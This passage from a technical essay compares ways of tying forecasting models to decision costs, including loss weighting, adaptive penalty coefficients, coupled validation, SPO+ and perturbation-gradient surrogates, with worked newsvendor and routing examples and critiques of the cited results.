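The same reasoning works for any number of cases, as long as the model has more parameters than cases and no case's features are a combination of the others'. If the training error goes to zero, weighted and unweighted training produce the same model. Zhai and colleagues show that this also holds if the weights change during training, and holds approximately for very wide neural networks. Regularization helps only if it clearly worsens the training fit. If the average training error can still fall below ε, a very wide network's forecasts differ from the unweighted network's by at most an amount on the order of √ε.

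These theorems assume long training and a linear or very wide model. Many demand forecasters are far from meeting these conditions. Demand is noisy, so a network that reproduced every past day exactly would usually forecast badly, and people stop training early or regularize enough to leave sizeable errors. The pinball loss is still vulnerable, because a network that reproduces every past demand exactly has zero loss at any ratio of weights, and its forecasts for those days include no safety margin. Lawless and Zhou's results are also consistent with weights having less effect on models that can fit the data closely, since their weights helped linear regression considerably and flexible random forests hardly at all.

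Weights can still help early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to distinguish the rare ones. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, the weights change the order in which the network learns the distinctions but not the final result.

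Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study an intermediate case that is common in practice, in which someone takes a large trained network and retrains only its last layer. Weights do work there, but the usual choice is too small. Let π be the share of rare cases, r the number of common cases for each rare one, and δ the number of retrained parameters per record. For squared error and bell-curve data, they show that the weight on rare cases that equalizes the two classes' error rates is

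r + (r − 1) × δ/(2π − δ).

If a fifth of the cases are rare, r is 4, and a designer would normally use a weight of 4. The formula gives 5 with ten records per parameter and 7 with five. With 2.5 or fewer, no finite weight is enough. In tests on photographs of faces, Stromberg and colleagues also found that smaller samples needed larger weights. They aim for equal error rates rather than low losses from decisions, but a designer faces a similar difficulty, because a weight that is right for one model and dataset may be wrong after the company collects more records or changes the network.

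For classifiers that fit the training data perfectly, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall more slowly as the classifier becomes more confident. With these losses, weights affect the final model again.

### Penalty coefficients and fixed requirements

Many designed penalties have the form

main loss + c × penalty term,

and someone has to choose c. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong approach when the penalty term represents a requirement that the model has to meet. One reason is that the right c may not exist. Suppose a delivery company may have at most 5 percent of its parcels late and can choose among three plans:

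| Plan | Cost | Late parcels | Cost plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| B | 90 | 5% | 90 + 5c |
| C | 60 | 10% | 60 + 10c |

Plan B is the cheapest plan that meets the requirement, but it beats A only if c is below 2 and beats C only if c is above 6, so no value of c selects it. Below 4, C scores best, though it has too many late parcels. Above 4, A does, though it costs more than necessary.

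Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in a continuous problem, minimizing cos x while keeping sin x below a limit. For convex problems, they show that a suitable c exists under standard conditions, but the designer still has to find it, and problems involving neural networks are rarely convex.

Finding the penalty coefficient c can take a lot of computation because each attempt means training the model again. In one example, a network was allowed to use at most half of its parameters, and a systematic search needed seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of that target. With several penalties, the designer has to choose the coefficients together, and trying seven values for each of three coefficients would take 343 runs.

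Their alternative is to state the limit and let the coefficient adjust during training. If g is the current value of the restricted quantity, the update is

new c = max(0, c + η × (g − limit)),

where η is a step size. The coefficient rises while the model violates the limit and falls when there is room to spare. Someone still has to choose η, but a poor choice mostly affects how well training works, whereas a poor choice of a fixed c changes the problem.

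Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty coefficients with an adjusting one on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 percent. None of the 20 fixed coefficients they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, produced an average of 70 percent. The 14 smallest gave between about 50 and 54 percent, and the other six gave 75 percent or more. For the adjusting coefficient, 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes. It reached 84 percent accuracy at the target, compared with 74 percent for the closest fixed penalty, and took about 5 percent more computing time per run. The comparison is somewhat harsh on fixed penalties because, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a finer search between the two values on either side of the target might well have found a good one.

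They also object that a penalty makes a requirement easy to weaken without anyone noticing. Lowering c looks like routine tuning, while raising the limit on late parcels from 5 to 6 percent is a visible change that a manager can question.

There are good arguments for penalties, many of which Ramirez and colleagues set out themselves. Many aims are preferences with no natural threshold, so a strict limit on them would be artificial. A penalty works with ordinary training software, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. Training with constraints can oscillate or fail to converge, and the usual fix adds settings of its own. A model that meets a limit on the training data may break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have the same weakness, and they argue for constraints only when a requirement isn't negotiable.

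Most decision costs fall outside that limit. The newspaper seller is willing to trade a shortage against a surplus at a rate set by prices, so the weights of 4 and 1 need no tuning. The objection is stronger for coefficients that no price determines, such as Lawless and Zhou's ν.

Even a fixed requirement sometimes translates directly into a penalty. A shop owner who insists on having enough stock on 95 percent of days can use the pinball loss and weight shortages 19 times as heavily as surpluses, which targets exactly that level. With weighted squared error, the owner would have to search for the right ratio, which is about 80 to 1 if demand follows a bell curve.

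## The case for choosing models by what their decisions cost

A designer who can't work out the right penalty can still try several models on past data and keep the one whose decisions would have cost least. This requires records of what happened and a way to calculate what each action would have cost, but no theory of which errors matter. Mortaz and Vinel's coupled validation is based on this idea and uses decision cost only to choose the hyperparameters.

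### How coupled validation works

| Step | Ordinary validation | Coupled validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Split the records at random into training, validation and test data. | The same. |
| 2 | Train one model for each hyperparameter setting, using the prediction loss. | The same. |
| 3 | Keep the setting with the lowest prediction loss on the validation data. | Turn each validation forecast into an action, work out what the action would have cost, and keep the setting with the lowest average cost. |
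| 4 | Measure the cost of decisions on the test data. | The same. |

Suppose the newspaper seller tries three settings that give forecasts of 97, 100 and 103 papers. Ordinary validation selects the setting that forecasts 100, the true mean, whereas coupled validation selects the one that forecasts 103, because ordering 103 papers has an expected cost of 35.8, compared with 39.9 for 100.

Mortaz and Vinel want to keep training models for accuracy, because accurate forecasts are the main reason to expect better decisions than past demand alone would give. Step 3 only compares trained models, so it works even though the gradient of the decision loss is usually zero. The method also works with any forecaster and any cost we can calculate. By contrast, Elmachtoub and Grigas's approach requires costs that are linear in the unknown quantities, and Bertsimas and Kallus's requires weights on past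 cases, which a neural network doesn't supply.

Choosing models by decision cost takes time mainly because it requires solving the decision problem for every validation case at every setting. With 20 settings and 1,000 validation cases, that is 20,000 problems. Mortaz and Vinel warn that this can take a long time if each problem is hard. Training on decision cost usually requires solving far more problems. SPO+ needed 50,000 solver calls to train one model on 1,000 cases, so tuning it over 20 settings would need a million. For this reason, Kazmi and Paskevich (2023), in *Incorporating downstream, task-specific information in forecasting models*, recommend putting costs into the hyperparameter search.

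### Planned cost and actual cost

The formula that Mortaz and Vinel print for step 3 doesn't match this procedure. It minimizes the average of

the lowest value of g(z, ŷ) over all allowed actions z,

which is what the decision maker expects to pay if the forecast ŷ is right. The argument needs g(a(ŷ), y), the cost of the chosen action under the actual outcome y.

In the experiments, each unit ordered costs 20, so someone who trusts a forecast of ŷ units will order that many and expect to pay 20ŷ. Choosing the model with the lowest planned cost would favour whichever one forecasts the least demand, and a model that always forecast zero would rank first. Likewise, a driver who chose a model by planned travel time would pick the one with the most optimistic forecasts.

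This is probably a slip in the notation. Mortaz and Vinel criticize an earlier method because it calculates costs from predicted values instead of true ones, and their code listing for coupled validation uses the actual demand.

### What the propositions prove

Their first proposition is that the setting chosen by coupled validation costs no more on the validation data than the one chosen by ordinary validation. With actual costs, this is true almost by definition, because both methods choose from the same settings and coupled validation picks the one with the lowest validation cost.

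The second proposition extends the result to test data, assuming they have the same distribution as the validation data. That assumption fails if, for example, the validation days are all in winter and the seller uses the model in summer. The proposition also treats the average costs as exact, whereas a real seller has to estimate them from a limited number of days. Mortaz and Vinel say the result still holds if the samples are large enough, but they don't say how large.

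Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a rough answer. Suppose the validation cases are independent and the possible costs span a range of width B. With K settings and n validation cases, the chosen setting's true average cost exceeds that of the best setting by at most

2B × √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 settings, 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.13B. With only 100 cases it rises to 0.41B, which guarantees very little. Reducing the number of settings from 100 to 10 helps much less than adding data, since with 1,000 cases the limit only falls to 0.11B.

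These are worst-case limits, but noise can matter even with only two models. Suppose the newspaper seller would order 110 papers using one model and 116.8 using the other. Ordering 116.8 is cheaper by 1.8 a day on average, but ordering 110 is cheaper by 6.8 on the 69 percent of days when demand is below 110. The larger order's advantage comes mostly from the 20 percent of days with demand above 116.8, when it saves 27.3. The worse model will look cheaper in about one in ten samples of 100 validation days and about three in ten samples of 20 days.

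Ordinary validation is noisy too. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven published collections to see how often a search abandons a good setting for one that scores better on validation data but performs worse on new data. Among runs that had found a worthwhile improvement at some point, about 60 percent showed no such loss. In about 10 percent, the final setting was worse than the default or the first one tried. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) adds that the problem may become visible only after a search has tried many settings.

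Schneider and colleagues could compare the causes of a loss in one of the collections. Using 5,000 records instead of 500 cut the odds of a loss by 47 percent. Repeated cross-validation cut them by 38 percent compared with a single validation set. (Five-fold cross-validation splits the records into five parts and holds out each in turn.) The odds of a loss were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a regularized linear model.

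All these runs selected models by predictive performance, so they don't show how noisy selection by decision loss is. One comparison suggests that it could be noisier for some problems. Losses were slightly less frequent but about twice as large in searches guided by classification accuracy as in searches guided by the logarithmic score. Accuracy changes only when a forecast crosses a threshold, as the decision loss does in routing and other linear problems.

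### Experiments with the newsvendor problem

Mortaz and Vinel used the cost formula with the apparently swapped terms in their newsvendor experiments. They simulated demand as a linear, sinusoidal or piecewise linear function of either one feature or the sum of ten, plus random noise. Their only real dataset, the concrete data, has 1,030 samples.

In the plain version of each method, the seller orders the forecast quantity. For the simulated data, these forecasts come from a neural network. The hedged version is Bertsimas and Kallus's nearest-neighbour method, which plans from the k most similar past cases. The value of k is chosen by validation and ranges from 1, which uses only the closest case, to values so large that the features hardly matter. The table gives average costs over ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation.

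| Data | Plain, ordinary | Plain, coupled | Past demand only | Hedged, ordinary | Hedged, coupled | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one feature | 488.12 | 487.33 | 601.66 | 438.91 | 421.76 | 390.22 |
| Sinusoidal, one feature | 188.24 | 150.29 | 133.09 | 113.01 | 111.73 | 99.91 |
| Piecewise, one feature | 6,840.11 | 6,752.31 | 5,330.92 | 4,279.88 | 4,223.81 | 2,111.21 |
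| Linear, ten features | 4,703.82 | 4,606.64 | 4,441.33 | 4,320.20 | 4,259.53 | 3,999.04 |
| Sinusoidal, ten features | 192.33 | 166.74 | 145.19 | 143.48 | 141.15 | 98.33 |
| Piecewise, ten features | 49,774.92 | 49,395.22 | 32,921.44 | 16,199.36 | 16,144.98 | 15,098.10 |
| Concrete | 2,155.85 | 2,131.85 | 1,595.59 | 1,494.59 | 1,212.31 | 742.31 |

Coupling lowered the average cost in every row, but the size of the reduction varied widely. For the neural network on sinusoidal data with one feature, the cost fell by 20 percent. Even with perfect foresight, the cost there would be 99.91, because the seller still has to buy the goods. The decision loss, which is the cost above that minimum, fell by 43 percent, from 88.3 to 50.4. On linear data with one feature, the cost fell by less than 0.2 percent. Mortaz and Vinel report no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether the smallest differences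 are due to chance.

They also tried three other forecasters on the data with one feature. On the sinusoidal data, coupling cut the cost by 9 percent for a random forest, 7 percent for gradient boosting (which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors) and less than 1 percent for the lasso, a regularized linear model. They suggest that the neural network gained most because it has more hyperparameters to choose.

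Hedging generally reduced costs more than coupling did. In every row, the hedged method with ordinary validation had lower costs than the plain forecast with coupled validation. Coupled plain forecasts still had higher costs than ignoring the features and planning from past demand, both on the sinusoidal data and on the concrete data, where the difference was a third. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of hedging, because the hedged method uses nearest neighbours and there are no results for plain nearest-neighbour forecasts. In a further test on sinusoidal data, the hedged method was best at every noise level, while coupling helped plain forecasts most when noise was high.

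This fits the newspaper example. If all the candidates estimate the mean, coupled validation can only pick one that happens to err in a useful direction. Choosing the forecast of 103 saves 4.1 of the 11.9 that the seller loses by ordering the mean. Saving the rest requires a method that accounts for the spread of demand.

The hedged method gained most on the concrete data, where coupling cut the cost by 19 percent. But the code listing for ordinary validation seems to contain a mistake, because it picks the k with the lowest average forecast instead of the lowest forecast error. If Mortaz and Vinel ran the code as printed, their baseline used a poorly chosen k, and the gain over correct ordinary validation could be smaller.

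### Giving validation more to choose from

The newspaper seller could add a safety margin to the forecast and treat its size as another hyperparameter. If the forecast is 100 papers and the possible margins are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, a margin of 15 has the lowest expected cost. That cost is 28.1, almost the same as the expected cost of ordering the exact quantile.

Smets, Toubeau and colleagues (2025), in *Value-oriented price forecasting for arbitrage strategies of Energy Storage Systems*, apply the same idea to the training loss. They train a neural network for each combination of the loss's settings and keep the network that earns the most on validation data. The settings include the power to which the loss raises each error and the weight it gives to capturing price changes over the forecast period. The designer still chooses the general form of the loss but doesn't have to guess its settings.

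Smets and colleagues apply their method to energy storage in the Belgian balancing market, where prices depend on whether the grid has too much or too little power. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again with new forecasts. They argue that methods which train through the optimization step don't suit this arrangement, because the controller never carries out most of each plan. Selecting models by profit avoids the problem because it counts only the profit from the steps actually taken. Over two months of test data, profits were 13 to 176 percent higher than with conventional forecasts, depending on the type of storage. That gain combines the effects of a more flexible loss and of selection by profit.

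Kazmi and Paskevich used this kind of model selection for a battery that limits a building's peak electricity demand. Forecasts that are too high make the controller discharge the battery at peak times, which helps. But if the forecasts are too high all day, the battery doesn't recharge for the next peak. A useful bias therefore has to come at the right hours, which a fixed penalty on overestimates can't ensure.

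They tuned seven hyperparameters with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide which setting to try next. The most accurate model led to much higher costs than the model chosen for low cost, which did almost as well as perfect forecasts. But they appear to have run the search and measured the results on the same three months, so some of that success may be luck.

In *Partial VOROS*, Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2026) kept selection and testing separate when choosing alarm systems for hospital patients. The candidates were more than 140 classifiers that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The score reflects the costs of missed cases and false alarms, and counts only alarm thresholds at which enough alarms are correct and staff can respond to every alarm. In the table, a cost of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The lenient scenario requires 15 percent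 of alarms to be correct, and the strict one requires 50 percent.

| Basis for selection | First dataset, lenient | First dataset, strict | Second dataset, lenient | Second dataset, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and limits | 0.261 | 0.538 | 0.319 | 0.707 |
| Costs only | 0.261 | 0.640 | 0.319 | 0.772 |
| Share of deaths detected, within limits | 0.302 | 0.538 | 0.336 | 0.707 |

Using costs helped in the lenient scenario but made no difference in the strict one, where most of the selection rules picked the same classifier. In the strict scenario on the second dataset, the classifier selected using the full score met the limits on validation data but not on test data. Ratigan and colleagues attribute such failures to chance variation and suggest setting limits slightly stricter than necessary.

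A planner can also choose a different method for each situation. In *Prescribe-then-Select*, Iglesias, Villalobos Carballo and Bertsimas (2025) record what six planning methods would have cost on held-out cases, then train decision trees to choose a method from the day's features. If a second method is cheaper by at least δ on a share p of days, switching to it on those days saves at least δ × p on average. For example, if a tenth of days are holidays and switching saves 10 on each of them, the average cost per day falls by 1. Like Mortaz and Vinel's second proposition, this result assumes that the true average costs are known.

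Iglesias and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with different demand patterns for different kinds of day. In a newsvendor problem with four products and 750 to 1,500 records, the trees did modestly but significantly better than any single method. By about 2,000 records, one method was best almost everywhere, and the trees learned to use it. In a shipment problem, the gains appeared only above about 1,000 records and were larger with 3,000 to 5,000. Nearest-neighbour methods that did badly on average became useful because the trees applied them only on the kinds of day when they worked well.

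Some researchers go further and use decision performance to set a model's parameters. *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* (Kourentzes et al., 2019) does this with a combined measure of unmet demand and excess stock. Others combine selection with decision-focused learning, which trains the forecaster to lower decision loss. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) uses regret to choose hyperparameters for several such methods. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2026) treats the choice of surrogate loss as a hyperparameter, because no surrogate was best on all its test problems.

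### Missing costs and reuse

Choosing a model by the losses from its decisions requires knowing what would have happened under each candidate's action. A newsvendor with complete demand records can work this out easily, but a hospital's records show only how a patient responded to the dose given. In their work on treatment doses, Garriga and colleagues chose the basic hyperparameters by prediction error on observed outcomes, because choosing by the true quality of decisions would have used information that is available in a simulation but not in real patient records.

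Mortaz and Vinel warn that coupled validation biases forecasts by design, so the resulting models are unsuitable for pure prediction. A newspaper seller's accountant who wants to estimate next month's sales shouldn't use a forecast chosen because it runs slightly high. But the candidate models trained in step 2 don't depend on the costs, unless the training loss is one of the settings. The seller can keep them all and give the accountant the most accurate one. If the supplier changes its prices, the seller can repeat step 3 with the new costs without retraining.

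## The case for training on decision cost

Coupled validation can only choose among models that have already been trained, usually for accuracy. If all of them make errors that lead to bad decisions, it can't select a good one. Decision-focused learning instead uses decision cost to set the model's parameters. Its advocates argue that a model meant to reduce decision cost should be trained on it directly.

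They also argue that training on decision cost removes the need to work out in advance which forecast errors matter. When a buyer picks 5 items out of 20, a solver finds the selection that the current forecasts lead to, and the true value of that selection shows how much harm the errors did. The same procedure works if the buyer's budget changes.

Training on decision cost can make even a crude model useful. Elmachtoub and Grigas report that a linear model trained this way produced better routes than a random forest, even when the true costs were highly nonlinear. Case weights did not have this effect in Lawless and Zhou's test.

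The main obstacle is that the gradient of the decision loss is zero almost everywhere in linear problems.

### Differentiating through the optimization step

When the cost is smoothly curved, the action responds smoothly to the forecast and the chain rule of calculus applies. If θ is a model parameter, ŷ the forecast and a the action, the gradient of the cost g is

dg/dθ = ∂g/∂a × ∂a/∂ŷ × ∂ŷ/∂θ.

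The first factor comes from the cost formula, and ordinary neural-network software computes the last one. The middle factor is difficult to compute because a solver normally returns an action without showing how that action would change with the forecast.

The equations that hold at the optimum, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, supply the missing factor. Take the two power plants that must produce 10 units between them, where z units cost z²/2 + cz. In the best plan for the forecasts ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, one more unit must appear equally expensive at both plants:

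z₁ + ĉ₁ = z₂ + ĉ₂, with z₁ + z₂ = 10.

If ĉ₁ rises by a small amount ε, z₁ must fall by ε/2 and z₂ must rise by ε/2. Suppose ĉ₁ is too high by 1 and ĉ₂ too low by 1, so the plan is 4 and 6. One more unit actually costs 4 + c at the first plant and 6 + c at the second. Raising ĉ₁ by ε therefore changes the actual cost by

−(4 + c) × ε/2 + (6 + c) × ε/2 = ε.

The gradient is 1 for the first forecast and −1 for the second, so training lowers the first and raises the second, which corrects both errors.

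Training on decision cost, now called decision-focused learning, dates back to a 1997 paper by Bengio on portfolio selection, according to *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, 2023). In 2009, Kao and colleagues trained models for quadratic problems without constraints. Donti, Amos and Kolter differentiated through constrained quadratic problems in 2017, and by 2019 software could do this for general convex problems, according to *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025).

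For a linear problem, we can add a small curved term to the cost during training, as Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe did in 2019. Suppose two routes take 1 hour and 0.8 hours, but the forecasts are 1 and 1.1. The driver takes the first route and loses 0.2 hours. Now let the planner split traffic between the routes in shares w₁ and w₂, and add (μ/2) × (w₁² + w₂²) to the forecast cost. The share on the first route becomes

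w₁ = 1/2 + (ĉ₂ − ĉ₁)/(2μ), as long as this lies between 0 and 1.

With μ = 0.5, the planner sends 60 percent of the traffic along the first route. The gradient of the true cost is −0.2 with respect to the first forecast and 0.2 with respect to the second, so training raises the first forecast and lowers the second.

But someone has to choose μ. If the forecasts differ by more than μ, all traffic takes one route and the gradient is zero again. If μ is large, the model trains on mixed plans that a single van can't carry out.

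### SPO+, a surrogate for linear costs

Elmachtoub and Grigas keep the original problem and train on SPO+, which is convex. With w*(c) again the cheapest action under the costs c,

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c).

For the two routes, c is (1, 0.8) and ĉ is (1, 1.1), so c − 2ĉ is (−1, −1.4). The maximum is −1, and the loss is −1 + 2.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, twice the decision loss of 0.2.

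SPO+ has kinks, so it doesn't have an ordinary gradient everywhere. It does have a *subgradient*, which serves the same purpose in training:

2 × (w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c)).

The costs 2ĉ − c are the forecast with its error doubled, here (1, 1.4). The first route has the lower cost under them, but the second has the lower true cost, so the subgradient is 2 × ((0, 1) − (1, 0)) = (−2, 2). A step of size 0.05 against the subgradient raises the first forecast to 1.1 and lowers the second to 1.0. The driver now takes the better route, and SPO+ is zero.

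For two routes, the formula simplifies to

SPO+ = the larger of 0 and (true lead − 2 × forecast lead),

where the lead is the number of hours by which the truly better route is ahead. Training therefore continues until the forecast gives the better route at least half its true lead. This safety margin resembles the one in the hinge loss, a standard surrogate for classification errors. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ equals the hinge loss when the decision is a two-way classification.

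SPO+ can never be smaller than the decision loss, because no step in its derivation lowers the loss. Every action w that is best under the forecast has the same forecast cost, ĉ·w*(ĉ), so we can subtract 2ĉ·w from its true cost and add 2ĉ·w*(ĉ) without changing the loss. Next, we let w range over all allowed actions, not just those that are best under the forecast, which can only raise the maximum. Finally, we replace ĉ·w*(ĉ) with ĉ·w*(c), which is at least as large because w*(ĉ) is the cheapest action under the forecast. In the example, only this last step changes the loss, raising it from 0.2 to 0.4.

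Training with SPO+ requires only a solver that returns a best action, so the method also works for integer problems with linear costs. If both the forecaster and the decision problem are linear, duality turns training into one large linear program. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) combines this approach with the previous one by calculating a surrogate loss with a smoothed solver.

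The upper bound applies only to the forecast that enters the loss. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026), a study of batteries that buy and sell power, warns that adjusting a forecast after training can lead to a bad decision even when the SPO+ loss is zero. Forecasts of 1.1 and 1.0 have zero SPO+ loss here, but later capping every forecast at 1.0 would make the routes tie.

### What separates a surrogate from an ad hoc penalty

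People design surrogates by hand too. Elmachtoub and Grigas chose the factor of 2 in SPO+. Their formula needs known constraints and a cost that is linear in the unknown quantities, so it doesn't directly cover the newspaper seller's demand forecast. Differentiating through the optimum needs a smoothly curved cost, or a smoothing term that someone has to choose. But a designer does this work once for a whole class of problems, and the solver supplies the details of each one.

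A good surrogate loss is also *consistent*, meaning that minimizing it minimizes the expected decision loss, given unlimited data and a model that can take any form. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is consistent if the distribution of costs is symmetric about its mean and has positive density everywhere, a single action is best under the mean costs, and there is more than one action to choose from.

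The main step of the proof uses the fact that the average subgradient is zero at the minimum of the expected loss, so the average of w*(c) must equal the average of w*(2ĉ − c). If ĉ is the mean and the distribution of c is symmetric, 2ĉ − c has the same distribution as c, so the two averages are equal. The remaining conditions ensure that the mean is the only minimizer and that it leads to the best action.

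An ad hoc penalty can fail this test even when errors are symmetric. Suppose a designer decides that overestimating a travel time is three times as bad as underestimating it, and weights the squared errors accordingly. The motorway takes 40 minutes on average and the back road takes 35. In the symmetric case, both times follow independent bell curves, with standard deviations of 15 minutes and 1 minute. In the skewed case, the motorway takes 30 minutes on 80 percent of days and 80 minutes on the rest, and the back road always takes 35. With unlimited data, the three losses lead to these choices:

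| Training loss | Forecasts, symmetric case | Road taken | Forecasts, skewed case | Road taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 40 and 35 | back road | 40 and 35 | back road |
| Overestimates count three times | 33.5 and 34.6 | motorway | 33.8 and 35 | motorway |
| SPO+ | 40 and 35 | back road | motorway 2.5 minutes faster | motorway |

The ad hoc penalty lowers the motorway forecast more because the motorway's times vary more, and the driver loses 5 minutes a day on average. SPO+ avoids this in the symmetric case but makes the same mistake in the skewed case, where a forecast that the motorway is 2.5 minutes faster has an SPO+ loss of 0 on ordinary days and 50 on days with a jam, for an average of 10. Forecasting the correct means gives an average SPO+ loss of 19. For two roads, SPO+ favours the road that is faster on most days, even if it is slower on average.

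Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar counterexample with a skewed distribution, and another showing that symmetry alone isn't enough. Consistency is a minimum standard, which many improvised penalties fail. It doesn't show that SPO+ is better than squared error, which Elmachtoub and Grigas point out is also consistent.

*Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends the guarantee to limited data. It shows that a small excess in SPO+ loss limits the excess in decision loss. According to Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, this limit shrinks at a rate of 1/n^(1/4) for n records and a suitable model class, so halving it would take 16 times as many records. The result still requires roughly symmetric errors and a model family that contains the true model, and ordinary training also works well under those conditions.

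### Perturbation-gradient losses

Gupta and Huang wanted a guarantee for misspecified models, where decision-focused training should have the most to offer. They start from the cost that the planner expects to pay under the forecast,

V(ĉ) = the lowest value of ĉ·w over all allowed actions = ĉ·w*(ĉ).

If we add a tiny multiple λ of the true costs c to the forecast ĉ, the best action usually stays the same, because the forecast is still in the same cone. The planned cost V then rises by λ × c·w*(ĉ), so its slope in the direction of the true costs is c·w*(ĉ), the true cost of the chosen action, which is the decision cost. For the forecasts of 1 and 1.1, V(ĉ + λc) is the smaller of 1 + λ and 1.1 + 0.8λ. Near λ = 0 its slope is 1, the number of hours the driver spends on the first route.

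This slope still jumps when the action changes, so Gupta and Huang approximate it over a finite distance h:

- **Backward difference:** [V(ĉ) − V(ĉ − hc)] / h
- **Central difference:** [V(ĉ + hc) − V(ĉ − hc)] / (2h)

They call these perturbation-gradient losses. Both replace the jump with a ramp. The table compares them with SPO+ for several forecasts of the two routes, using h = 1 and subtracting the best possible cost of 0.8.

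| Forecast | Decision loss | SPO+ | Central difference | Backward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0.95 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 1, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SPO+ keeps growing as the forecast gets worse, although the driver never loses more than 0.2 hours. If a model can't get every case right, training it on SPO+ may worsen decisions in some cases to reduce a few huge losses in others. The new losses level off, so one very bad forecast can't dominate training, but it also provides no gradient. The central difference doesn't push the forecast of 1 and 1.5 in either direction, and with h below 0.5 it wouldn't push the forecast of 1 and 1.1 either. Training relies on other cases that lie on the ramp. In their experiments, Gupta and Huang start from the SPO+ solution, which should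 put more cases there.

Their main theorem shows that, with the backward difference, the model with the lowest loss makes decisions as good as those of the best model in the family as the number of records, n, grows. This holds even if the family doesn't contain the truth. When the allowed actions have flat sides, the gap in decision quality shrinks like 1/√n. Errors needn't be symmetric, but the forecasts must vary smoothly enough that few pile up at a boundary. The average difference between this loss and the true decision cost is at most proportional to h, while the slope of the ramp grows like 1/h. They recommend an h of about 1/√n, which makes the loss as smooth as possible without weakening the guarantee.

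The theorem assumes that someone finds the model with the lowest loss. The new losses aren't convex, and in the worst case minimizing them is computationally intractable. Gupta and Huang reply that even a convex surrogate isn't convex in a neural network's parameters.

Gupta and Huang tested the losses on a yes-or-no decision, fitting a straight line to data whose true relationship had a bend. SPO+ got worse as the bend sharpened, almost as quickly as squared error did, and also as the noise became more skewed. The perturbation-gradient losses deteriorated more slowly, and the shape of the noise hardly affected them. On the usual 5 × 5 grid of roads, the perturbation-gradient losses did about as well as SPO+.

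### Learning from cost evaluations alone

All these methods use the structure of the cost function, and SPO+ also needs the best action for every past case. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le) needs neither. Its method changes the model's parameters slightly in several directions, solves the decision problem with each changed model and records what the decisions would really have cost. Each direction then gets a weight proportional to

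e^(−cost/ε),

where ε is a "temperature" that controls how strongly cheaper directions count. The parameters move towards the weighted average of the directions.

Suppose the forecast for the second route is itself a parameter, now at 1.1, and the method tries 0.9 and 1.3. The first value leads to the faster route, at a cost of 0.8, and the second leads to the slower one, at a cost of 1. With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the forecast falls by 0.76 of a full step. If the method had tried 1.05 and 1.15, both would have led to the slower route and the forecast wouldn't have moved. The method therefore has to try values far enough from the current forecast to change the choice of route. The step also has to be long enough, or the model will need several steps to change the route, even though the method has already tried a value that does.

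Subtracting the cost of the best action from every probe leaves the weights unchanged, so the method doesn't require finding that action. It also works with approximate solvers and uncertain constraints. It still needs records or a simulator that can give the cost of decisions nobody has taken.

Nguyen and colleagues compared it with several decision-focused methods on five standard problems. On portfolio choice, its decision loss was 0.160 thousandths, compared with 0.262 for SPO+. On knapsack and scheduling problems, it was statistically indistinguishable from the best competing method. It performed worse on shortest-route problems, especially when the true costs were strongly nonlinear, where nine of ten runs reached their step limit.

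When the constraints were uncertain, the results depended on which quantity the model had to forecast. When it had to forecast a knapsack's capacity and the penalty for exceeding it was high, the method's loss was 0.48, against 2.52 for training on squared error and 0.82 for another method that learns by adding random noise to forecasts. When the item weights were unknown, the noise-based method did better, with a loss of 0.22 against 0.29. In a brass-making problem where the ore's metal content was uncertain, the method did about as well as training on squared error.

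The strongest argument for training on decision cost comes from the problem of dividing a city into delivery districts. Finding the best division of 60 areas into 10 districts can take about 400 days of processor time. An existing method, DistrictNet, learns from optimal solutions for small cities. PolyStepOR trained the same network using only estimated routing costs. Over 35 test problems, its average cost was 554.0, against 557.7 for DistrictNet, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On a 2,000-area map of the Paris region, DistrictNet's published cost was 2.3 percent higher than PolyStepOR's, but that comparison uses the best of ten PolyStepOR runs.

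Training still takes many solver calls. If an update tries 250 changed models on 32 cases each, it needs 8,000. The theory guarantees only that training approaches, to within some remaining error, a point where small changes to the model hardly affect a smoothed version of the cost. The decisions at that point may not be optimal.

### Cutting the cost of repeated solving

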